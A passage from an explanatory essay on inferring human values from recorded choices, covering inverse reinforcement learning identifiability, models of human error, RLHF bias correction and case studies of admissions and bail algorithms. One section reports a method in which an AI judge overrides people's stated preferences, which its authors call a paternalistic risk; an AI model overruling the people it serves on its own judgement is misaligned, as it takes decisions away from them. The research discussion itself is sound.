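With σ = 1, both rewards predict that the driver turns left 73% of the time. If roadworks swap the destinations, so that left leads to Y and right leads to X, and both rewards stay the same, the true reward favours turning right while the rival still favours turning left. This is a numerical example of Sen's problem, since the original left turn was a means of reaching X under the true reward but an end in itself under the rival.

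The analyst has to hold the rewards fixed because the formula for r_h contains the transition probabilities. If the analyst recalculated r_h after the swap, it would reward the right turn, and the two rewards would agree again. But recalculating it assumes that the driver cares about X, which the record leaves open.

Rawat and Rust give a practical version of the example. Suppose a self-driving car learns a reward from city traffic, and the reward mixes up what drivers want with how city traffic behaves. The car may drive well in the city but fail in the countryside. A wrong reward that fits the same choices as the right one can thus fail in new surroundings, just as a clone does.

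Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if the demonstrator follows the softmax rule, every reward that explains the policy in a given environment has the form r_h for some h. The policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. With 100 states and 4 actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

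This ambiguity is worse than the one in the ledger, which records of a few young and very sick patients would have removed. Cao and colleagues assume that the analyst knows what the demonstrator would do in every state, as an endless record would show, and the 100 numbers can still take any values.

### Watching the same person in a different environment

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call ambiguity representational when two reward functions are just different ways of writing the same values. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same decisions in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also count the constant reward as representational ambiguity. It makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behaviour and no experiment can rule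 it out.

Ambiguity is called experimental when two rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. For example, suppose an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. Only x may be rewarding, or square y may also be rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y must be worth something, and the distances indicate how much.

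Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need few experiments to learn an agent's values. The experimenter pairs off the states, lets the agent choose one from each pair, and repeats this with the chosen states until only the best is left. The same procedure finds the worst state. The experimenter then has the agent compare each remaining state with a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Because a single experiment can include all the comparisons in a round, about 21 experiments would be enough to place 100 states on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.01. Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic.

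Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough without such control. Suppose an analyst observes the policies of two demonstrators who share a reward function but face different transition probabilities or discount the future differently. If the two situations differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to the addition of a constant.

In the left-turn example with σ = 1, the logarithm of the odds of turning left measures how much better left is than right. It is the sum of any preference for the left turn itself and any preference for where the turn leads. The swap reverses only the second. If the driver turns left 73% of the time before the swap and 27% afterwards, the log odds go from +1 to −1. Half their sum, 0, is the preference for turning left, and half their difference, 1, is the preference for X over Y. If the driver had kept turning left 73% of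 the time, the same calculation would have given 1 for the turn and 0 for the destination.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a condition for "differ enough" that an analyst can check from the transition probabilities and discount factors. A moderate difference was enough on a simulated grid of 100 squares, where one demonstrator's moves went astray 20% of the time and another's 40%.

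They also found that no number of demonstrators is enough when part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of anything the person does. A nurse may much prefer quiet days to busy ones, but if the nurse cannot affect how many patients turn up, choices about which patient to see will not reveal that preference. This gap may be harmless, because a preference that cannot affect choices is not needed to predict them. In a grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the true reward. But after observing demonstrators under four wind patterns, they recovered a reward that led to the right behaviour under a new pattern.

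Another way to remove ambiguity is to restrict the rewards under consideration, for example to those that depend on the state and not on the action. This rules out rewarding the left turn itself. Under this restriction and some others, a method called adversarial IRL can recover a reward that carries over to new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. With such a reward the robot learned a new way to crawl, whereas a robot trained with a rival imitation method failed completely. For human values, though, the restriction is strong. It assumes that people care about acts only for their results, which is not true of someone who refuses to lie whatever the consequences.

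### Why an archive rarely meets the conditions

Suppose that, halfway through the period the ledger covers, the health service starts sending an ambulance for any very sick patient the clinic turns away. Until then, seeing the sicker patient was also the way to get that patient treated. Like the swap in the driver example, the ambulance means that two motives that used to lead to the same choice can now lead to different ones. A nurse who only wants patients treated can see the milder case and leave the other to the ambulance, while a nurse who thinks it right to see the sickest person in the room will still see the sicker patient.

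To use this change, the software team would have to know when the ambulances started, what happened to the patients they collected, and whether the nurse knew about them. The theorems assume that the transition probabilities are known and that the demonstrator acts on the correct ones. If the nurse expected the ambulance to come late, continuing to see the sickest patient would be little evidence of the nurse's values. An analyst who knows the reward can sometimes infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that took winning the game as the server's reward and inferred what the players believed about their serves. A record of choices alone is not usually enough to infer both values and beliefs.

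The reward must also stay the same across the two environments. That is plausible for one nurse over a few months. But in an archive covering decades, the circumstances and the decision-makers tend to change together, so a change in behaviour could reflect either one. The analyst also cannot choose which changes took place, as Amin and Singh's experimenter can.

The theorems also require the probability of every action in every state. An archive may contain only one case of a given kind, and a single decision is weak evidence of how often the same person would have decided the other way. Two environments may differ enough in theory, but so slightly that small errors in the estimated probabilities outweigh the difference.

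Finally, Cao and colleagues assume that the demonstrator follows the softmax rule exactly, and that σ and the discount factor are known. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to a wider class of rules, but accept that real people do not follow the idealised model. Accounting for systematic mistakes would require further assumptions.

Economists often make up for missing evidence by assuming part of the answer. For example, they may set the reward for one action in each state to a fixed value, such as zero for a reader who gives up on a serial. This can be reasonable, but Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly, so the error can't be found by checking the fit.

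### Where the method has worked

The largest published application of IRL is in Google Maps. According to Rawat and Rust, it used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route. For driving worldwide, a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties got 43% of trips right and the learned reward got 50%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% gain is for two-wheelers, for which they had no worldwide data.

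These figures measure how well the system predicts the routes people take, but people may take a route out of habit or because an app suggested it. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several reward functions can produce the same trips. This ambiguity is probably less of a problem here than in most archives, because the road network is known and each turn leads where the map shows. Each destination also makes a slightly different problem, so the trips show people weighing the same kinds of road in many situations. The reward also has a practical advantage over a clone. Google can score each road segment once, store the scores, and use ordinary search to find the best route to any destination, whereas a clone would have to work out every turn again for each request.

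Rawat and Rust's other main example is a study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), including Rust. Denmark had long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate had varied too little to show how people would respond to a lower one. The study estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated what they would do under other taxes. It concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These effects are model predictions that nobody has observed in Denmark.

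A prediction of this kind can be sound even if the reward is ambiguous. In the left-turn example, suppose the city charges a toll of 2 for turning left but doesn't change where each turn leads. Under both the true reward and the rival, going left is then worth −1 and going right is worth 0, so both predict that the driver will switch to the right. Adding a known charge to an action leaves every reward in the family giving the same prediction, but changing where actions lead can make their predictions differ. A car tax looks more like the toll than the swap, although it also affects the resale value people can expect in later years.

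Field experiments provide a more direct test. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, one from 2006 and one from 2026, that estimated preferences only from people whose circumstances had not changed. Both accurately predicted how a second group would behave after the experimenters changed its circumstances.

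## Telling values apart from mistakes

The clinic also keeps a log of patients who phone in the afternoon to ask for a same-day slot, which the nurse can grant or refuse. On most afternoons, 70% of callers with a severity score above 5 get a slot, but on Friday afternoons only 40% do. The nurse may be following a rule of holding back Friday slots for anyone who suddenly gets worse, because the clinic closes at weekends. Or the nurse may be tired by then and find it easier to say no. The system that takes over from the nurse should copy the Friday pattern only if it comes from the rule.

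Data from more Fridays would not show which explanation is true if both predict the same log. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of this. A method that uses only the log has the same chance of recommending "hold slots back" whichever explanation is true. If that chance is 70%, the method is right 70% of the time when the nurse is following a rule, but only 30% of the time when the nurse is tired. The two figures cannot total more than 100%, so the method does no better than a coin toss under at least one explanation.

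A real log may contain clues, since tiredness should also raise refusals at the end of other long days, whereas a rule about weekends should also apply before public holidays. But these clues only help someone who already has a view of how tiredness affects people's choices.

### Any values can explain any behaviour

Such views belong in the planner, which turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Their learner has an easier job than the software team because it is told how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

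Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. The nurse's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to cure the sick, wanting them to get worse or wanting to collect stamps, given a suitable planner for each. Watching the nurse in a different environment does not narrow down the rewards, as it can with a rational demonstrator, because every reward function still has a planner that fits the behaviour in every environment.

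A machine cannot get around this by choosing a policy that is safe under all the candidate rewards. A policy's regret is how far its total reward falls short of the best possible total. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, for every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. In a single choice between granting and refusing, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin is the safest policy, but its regret is still 1 if one option is worth 1 and the other −1.

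Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward, which fit the behaviour perfectly but are useless as accounts of what the person wants. The table compares them with the intended pair, assuming fatigue is the true explanation.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Usually picks the best action, but less reliably when tired | Higher when sicker callers get slots | Grant slots on Fridays as on other days |
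| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and returns the nurse's policy | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the nurse does in that situation, 0 for anything else | Copy the nurse, including the Friday refusals |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the nurse does, 0 for anything else | Avoid whatever the nurse would do |

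### Why simplicity may not help

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. This principle, Occam's razor, favours "plus" over "quus" in Kripke's example. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether it also favours the intended pair. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity.

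Suppose the shortest program for the nurse's policy is a million bits long. Applying a planner to a reward produces the policy, and the code to do that might take another 100 bits. So any pair that fits the policy must be at least 999,900 bits long, because a shorter one would give a shorter program for the policy. Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy with a few more lines, again perhaps 100 bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most 1,000,100 bits long, within 200 bits of the simplest possible pair.

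We can also build another pair from the intended one by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back before planning. This pair produces the same behaviour, but it implies that the nurse wants sick people to go without care and consistently fails to bring that about. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

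These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent one in which the intended pair is written as "0" and everything else takes millions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the basic steps above are short, but "reasonable" has no settled definition.

They then argue that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify in intricate detail how far people fall short of their goals in every situation. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and people, and even with the order in which questions are asked. Finally, people have long looked for a simple theory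 of human rationality without finding one.

### Could the intended pair be the simplest after all?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the policy, but not that the intended pair must be more complex. People presumably do pursue goals with fallible minds, so the shortest program for the nurse's policy might work by applying the intended planner to the intended reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each must contain that program plus a few lines. On this view, Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments show that the intended pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy, as their conclusion requires.

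Kokotajlo added that the same reasoning would count against Occam's razor in physics. A physical theory combines laws with initial conditions, and anyone with a complete list of events could use it to build degenerate combinations of the two. Most people still expect simplicity to lead to the right laws.

Armstrong answered that the intended pair carries extra information, because one can work out from it which of the nurse's acts are biases and how serious they are. The degenerate pairs give only trivial answers, since the nurse never errs under the first two and every act is an error of the same size under the third. A program for the intended pair has to produce both the policy and this complicated list of biases, so it must be longer than a program for the policy alone, unless there is a short way to derive the list from the policy, which nobody has found. Kokotajlo replied that this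 argument assumes its conclusion, because if the intended pair is the shortest route to the policy, the list of biases adds no length to the program. Armstrong agreed that this was possible but counted the failure to find a short derivation as evidence against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward fits any policy. They also proved that, in a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest and the mirror image is about as simple as the intended pair. They conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate pairs, but Kokotajlo is right that they have not proved it.

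The mirror image is a problem even if Kokotajlo is right about the rest, and the comparison with physics seems to break down here. A physical theory with two cancelling minus signs makes the same predictions as the original, so choosing it does no harm. A machine that learns values keeps the reward and discards the planner, which leaves it with one minus sign. If the intended pair is simpler by only a few bits, and a different programming language could remove that advantage, simplicity is a poor safeguard against a machine that pursues the opposite of what people want.

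### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Here, behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the further premise is a normative assumption, such as "tiredness is not a good reason to turn away a sick caller". With that assumption, the software team can treat at least some Friday refusals as mistakes.

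People constantly make judgements like this about one another, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. The two researchers hope that a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data. Ruling out the three degenerate pairs is easy, but Armstrong expects slightly less degenerate ones to take their place, and he thinks that excluding all of them could amount to defining the intended pair by hand.

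Armstrong goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, concluding that a person's preferences are an interpretation others choose to adopt, not a fact about the world. People find this interpretation natural because they understand one another through empathy. An AI without empathy could predict human behaviour perfectly, conclude that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong.

The commenter Veedrac objected that preferring a happy life to one of pure agony is a fact about a person, and compared preferences to temperature. We can measure temperature on many scales, including ones that run backwards, yet some things really are hotter than others. The theorem does not refute this, because it only covers what can be inferred from behaviour. If liking something is a state of the brain, evidence about the brain might help.

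In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and be judging from his manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning would see whether she was judging by the cards or by Bob's manner. But they would first need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, which also requires assumptions.

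### How much a slightly wrong planner matters

In practice, researchers assume a planner, such as the softmax rule, and accept that it is only roughly right. Whether this is good enough depends on how errors in the planner affect the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for the softmax rule. An analyst who assumes this rule will infer a reward function with the right best actions if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact frequencies.

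Suppose that the nurse is tired on Fridays, and that granting a slot to a caller with a score above 5 is best on any day. The nurse grants 70% of requests on other afternoons, so with σ = 1 the analyst infers that granting is better than refusing by 0.85. If the nurse granted 55% on Fridays, the analyst would still infer that granting is better, but only by 0.20. At 40%, the analyst would infer that refusing is better by 0.41, and the system would learn to turn sick people away on Fridays. Mistakes change which action looks best only when they outnumber the right choices, and the analyst then mistakes them for part of the nurse's values.

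The guarantee covers only which actions are best. If the analyst also needs to rank the other policies, for example to choose between two imperfect schedules, the softmax rule tolerates only an error in σ, which stretches or shrinks all the rewards without changing their order. The older assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error.

The analyst also has to know how much the person discounts the future. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor γ can make the inferred reward differ from the true one by about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that the two rank all policies alike and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. In 2022, they had supposed that a small error in γ would lead to only a small error in the inferred values.

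Suppose the nurse can deal with a complaint today or tomorrow, and prefers today by 1 unit. The nurse's discount factor is 0.90, but the analyst assumes 0.91. The analyst might then infer that dealing with the complaint costs 909 today or 1,000 tomorrow. With the assumed discount factor, tomorrow's cost counts as 910, so today is better by 1, which matches the nurse's behaviour. With the true discount factor, tomorrow's cost counts as 900, so waiting is better by 9, which reverses the nurse's preference. The inferred reward belongs to the family r_h from the previous section, with h equal to 910 today and 1,000 tomorrow. These amounts cancel with the assumed discount factor but not with the true one.

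Errors about the consequences of actions have the same effect. Both kinds of error are likely in practice, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Inferring these quantities along with the rewards is difficult. By Rawat and Rust's count, the analyst in the earlier example with 100 states and 4 actions would have to find 40,301 unknowns from the same 300 numbers.

These are worst cases, though. The reward in the example includes penalties of around 1,000 to account for a preference of 1 unit, and a sensible analyst might rule it out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed.

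### Building and learning models of human error

One response is to build a more realistic planner. People often seem to discount the future hyperbolically, for example dividing a reward by 1 plus the delay in days. Suppose phoning a housebound patient takes a nurse 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 10 a day later. A week ahead, the effort counts as 6/8, or 0.75, and the benefit as 10/9, or 1.11, so the nurse plans to make the call. On the day, the effort counts as 6 and the benefit as 10/2, or 5, so the nurse puts it off. An analyst who assumed ordinary discounting with γ = 0.95 would conclude that the nurse values the call at less than about 6.3. Evans and colleagues (2016) adapted IRL to people who discount in roughly this way.

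*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises this and two later experiments. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested IRL with many models of irrationality from psychology and found that a wrong planner could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the planner became more accurate. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. They also found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour if the analyst knows its form, much as the frequency of mistakes shows the strength of a preference under the softmax rule.

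Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead of building it by hand. They learned the planner and the reward in two separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties. Separating the steps avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only if something besides behaviour determines either the planner or the reward, such as tasks in which researchers already know what the person wants.

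Researchers are still building planners for particular biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who plan with a simplified picture of their situation, which leaves out whatever they fail to attend to. The method calculates how likely a person's actions would be under each possible picture, then finds the attention biases that best explain the actions overall. This works only if there are few enough possible pictures to check them all.

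### People who are still learning

A newly qualified nurse will make mistakes that an experienced one would not. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone whose choices improve with experience, such as a viewer still finding out which films they like.

The first case is a learner whose average regret per choice falls towards zero. An observer can work out what the learner likes best by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. In the simplest setting, where the situation doesn't change, an observer who acts on these guesses has a total regret at most 1 higher than the learner's. But no method can reliably determine how much the learner likes each of the other options. For example, a viewer who soon settles on thrillers may never show whether they prefer comedies or horror films.

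The second kind of learner follows the softmax rule, using estimates of each option's value that become more accurate with time. This learner continues to choose less attractive options occasionally, so the observer can recover how strong the preferences are if σ is known and the rewards have a fixed total. As in Chan and colleagues' experiments, mistakes of a known form make the values easier to infer. Guarantees for this learner on two other measures of error have been conjectured but not proved.

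In both models, the mistakes that come from inexperience die out. The nurse's Friday fatigue might not.

### A bias that actions cannot reveal

Suppose the nurse refers patients to one of two physiotherapists and learns from the results. The first helps 50% of patients and the second helps 80%. The nurse correctly remembers 90% of the successes but misremembers 30% of the failures as successes. The first physiotherapist therefore seems to the nurse to help 60% of patients (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) and the second 78%. A nurse with a perfect memory, working with physiotherapists who actually helped 60% and 78% of patients, would make each referral with the same probability.

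Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that this holds for any number of referrals, provided the two nurses start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. An observer who sees only the referrals cannot tell whether the nurse is biased. In simulations, several kinds of classifier got 50% right, the same as guessing. An observer who also saw how the patients did could tell the two nurses apart.

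The proof covers biases that stay the same whatever the person believes. It doesn't cover confirmation bias, which makes people dismiss bad news more readily when they are more confident. Biechy and colleagues show that a person with this bias may settle on a worse option and never leave it. In one simulation with four options, the biased chooser's regret after 1,000 rounds was 17 times that of an unbiased one. It is not known whether an observer could detect this bias from actions alone.

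An observer who can intervene can detect the bias by making the person's chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, whereas a biased person explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two types almost completely. A gentler version, which lets people choose freely and interferes only when they pick the option under test, took 27 rounds. The method can fail for biases that do not depend on belief. Biechy and colleagues did not test it on people, and they say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use and that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. The method also cannot be applied to archives of past decisions, because it requires intervening while the person is still choosing.

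### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate the reward and the planner at the same time. Their subjects are three language models playing games in which self-interest conflicts with other goals, such as sharing a resource that can run out. The reward has weights for the player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. The planner gives each action a the probability

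P(a | s) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω) p_full(a | s) + ω p_one(a | s)] + ε/n

where n is the number of available actions. With probability ε, the player has a lapse and picks at random. Otherwise the player looks only one round ahead with probability ω, and considers the rest of the game with probability 1 − ω. Both p_full and p_one follow the softmax rule, with an added tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action, and p_full also discounts later rounds. A small contribution to a shared fund might reflect indifference to the partner, short-sightedness or heavy discounting. The method therefore estimates a range of plausible combinations instead of settling on one.

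This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the method has normative assumptions built in. It allows only a few kinds of error. It also assumes by default that players plan ahead and choose well, and departs from that only as far as their choices require. It treats the players' beliefs as known, since the researchers told each player exactly how the partner would behave.

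Allowing for errors in this way predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did. A model fitted to one game also helped predict choices in the others. To check the inferred preferences, Abels and colleagues gave the language models written instructions about what to care about. The correlation between the instructed and inferred weights was between 0.87 and 0.92 across the three games. But when the instructions were to care only about the environment, the inferred weight on the environment should have been 1, and it averaged 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third. The method may have inferred the wrong weights in the third game, or the models may not have followed their instructions, and the test cannot show which.

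Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the judgement about errors to another AI model. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and a language model then trains on that reward. The usual method gives every comparison the same reliability, β, which plays the role of 1/σ in the softmax rule. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

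β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which a comparison starts to lose much of its weight and k controls how sharply the weight falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a comparison with D = 0.1 gets a reliability of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

They tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, using simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Before this training, the language model answered 42% of the questions correctly. Training with a fixed reliability lowered this to under 2%, while training with the adjusted reliability raised it to 68%. The size of the gain depended on how accurately the judge detected each type of bias. The adjusted method beat the fixed one by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, but by at most one point on the four types where it was below 55%.

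Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI overrule people's stated preferences risks being paternalistic, but respond that they allow it only for biases that psychologists have studied for decades. They could also check which preferences were mistakes because their questions had an answer key, but there is no such key for the nurse's Friday refusals.

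## What official and legal records show and leave out

Some official archives make mistakes easier to identify because they record what happened after each decision. When a judge releases a defendant before trial and the defendant never returns to court, the release looks like a mistake. But these archives also have gaps, which can make a decision that reflects the decision-maker's values look like a mistake, or the reverse.

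Decision-makers often act on facts that nobody writes down, such as how ill a patient looks, so a sound choice can seem odd to someone who reads only the record.

Many archives also record outcomes for only one of the options. A clinic, for example, learns how a patient did after an appointment but may never hear from a patient its nurse turned away. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome of a case. Because the nurse's decisions determined which outcomes are missing, the patients without outcomes are not a random sample, and an analyst cannot safely infer their outcomes from those of the other patients.

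An analyst may also fail to measure some of what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. Suppose the nurse sees a mildly ill patient whose carer can't come back another day. An analyst who judges the nurse only by how many patients end up in hospital will count that as an error.

### The St George's admissions program

In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, decided to automate the first round of student selection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors turned down about three quarters of the school's 2,500 yearly applicants on their written applications alone. Franglen, one of those assessors, studied how he and his colleagues chose, then wrote a program to mimic them. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979, the program and the assessors graded the same applicants and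 agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial screening.

Franglen did by hand roughly what behavioural cloning does automatically. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how he analysed the staff's choices and modified the program until its scores matched theirs. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. When an internal review found these rules, Franglen assured his colleagues that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

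In December 1986, two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission could have served a formal non-discrimination notice but decided not to. A minister's answer in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, confirms that the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures (*St. George's Medical School*, 1988). The school also offered places to three people it had turned down.

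The program's high rate of agreement with the assessors did not show that it was fair. If 60 applicants lost interviews because of the penalties and 60 others were interviewed instead, the penalties changed at most 6% of the decisions. A program without them could have matched the assessors almost as well. Even with that rate of agreement, the program and the assessors would have graded at least 100 applicants a year differently. The assessors may have noticed something in those applications that the rules did not cover.

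The editorial argues that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system. That fairly describes the pattern of choices, but it doesn't show what the selectors cared about. Some may have preferred white men as future colleagues. Others may have expected women to take time off for their families, or people with foreign names to speak poor English, and used sex and surname as rough guides. A selector really worried about English would have ignored the surname of an applicant who had grown up in London, but the program would still have deducted points. The editorial adds that everyone who applied on this form would have had a good command of English, so the worry was groundless.

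There is some evidence that prejudice played a part. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020), one of the two lecturers, recalls that most of his colleagues ostracised him and that he was warned the school might now be "overrun" by poor-quality students from ethnic minorities. If the selectors shared that attitude, the program did act on one of their values. On the other hand, 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, though this is weak evidence because nobody knew how many ethnic minority applicants each school had.

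The program certainly passed on the selectors' habit of discriminating, and for some of them the habit probably expressed a value. But the selectors presumably also wanted to find good doctors, and the program had no such aim to correct the habit. IEEE Spectrum points out that discrimination was rampant at British universities at the time, but St George's had written its own into a computer program, which gave the commission concrete evidence of it.

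### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

Unlike the selectors at St George's, bail judges in New York City had an agreed standard for measuring their mistakes, because state law told them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested there between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict each defendant's risk of failing to appear from age, current charge and criminal record.

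The judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. The judges had also jailed many people whose predicted risk was much lower. In a simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear.

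These estimates depend on guesses about what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a defendant because of unrecorded facts, such as courtroom behavior. The jailed defendants would then be riskier than released defendants with the same record, and the program would look better than it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so both groups saw similar defendants. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90 and strict judges release 80. The program picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. Because a judge had released all 90, the archive shows what the remaining 80 did. Their failures can then be compared, without guessing, with those of the 80 whom the strict judges released. In this test, the program reduced failures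 as much as stricter judges did while jailing about half as many extra people. The method cannot test the release of defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed.

The judges might also have had aims besides getting people to court, and might have released defendants who were likely to miss a hearing but unlikely to hurt anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such aims and found that the program's choices could reduce every category of crime they measured, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in who was jailed, so those aims can't explain why the judges did worse.

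In another test, researchers trained a second program to predict the judges' own decisions. This behavioural clone made better release decisions than the judges did. If the judges had departed from their usual pattern because of useful facts missing from the file, a clone without those facts should have done worse. The departures therefore seem to have been mostly noise. This is an exception to the rule that imitation can at best match the people it imitates, because a clone of many inconsistent decisions can average out some of the inconsistency.

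The judges may still have had aims that nobody measured. For example, a judge may have released a defendant despite knowing she was a risk, because she was caring for a small child. Kleinberg and colleagues could count that release as a mistake only because they took from the law the assumption that nothing but the risk of failing to appear should matter.

A later study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, looked for signs that judges used unrecorded information when they overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did not do worse, so some judges may have known something useful that the algorithm did not. Here too, a merciful override would count as an error if the defendant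 then got into trouble.

A program that predicts an outcome doesn't reproduce the judgement people would make about it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) notes that courts use predictions of reoffending, which are factual, to make normative decisions about bail and sentencing. In one experiment, summarised by the University of Toronto, some people recorded whether dogs in pictures were large, aggressive or badly groomed. Others judged whether the same dogs were fit to live in an apartment under a rule about those features. People were more willing to record a feature than to say that a dog broke the rule, so models trained on the factual labels predicted too many violations. This remained true even when the people recording the facts were given more context. A similar problem could affect an archive in which clerks recorded the facts of each case and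 an analyst later applied the rule to them.

### What an aid programme valued

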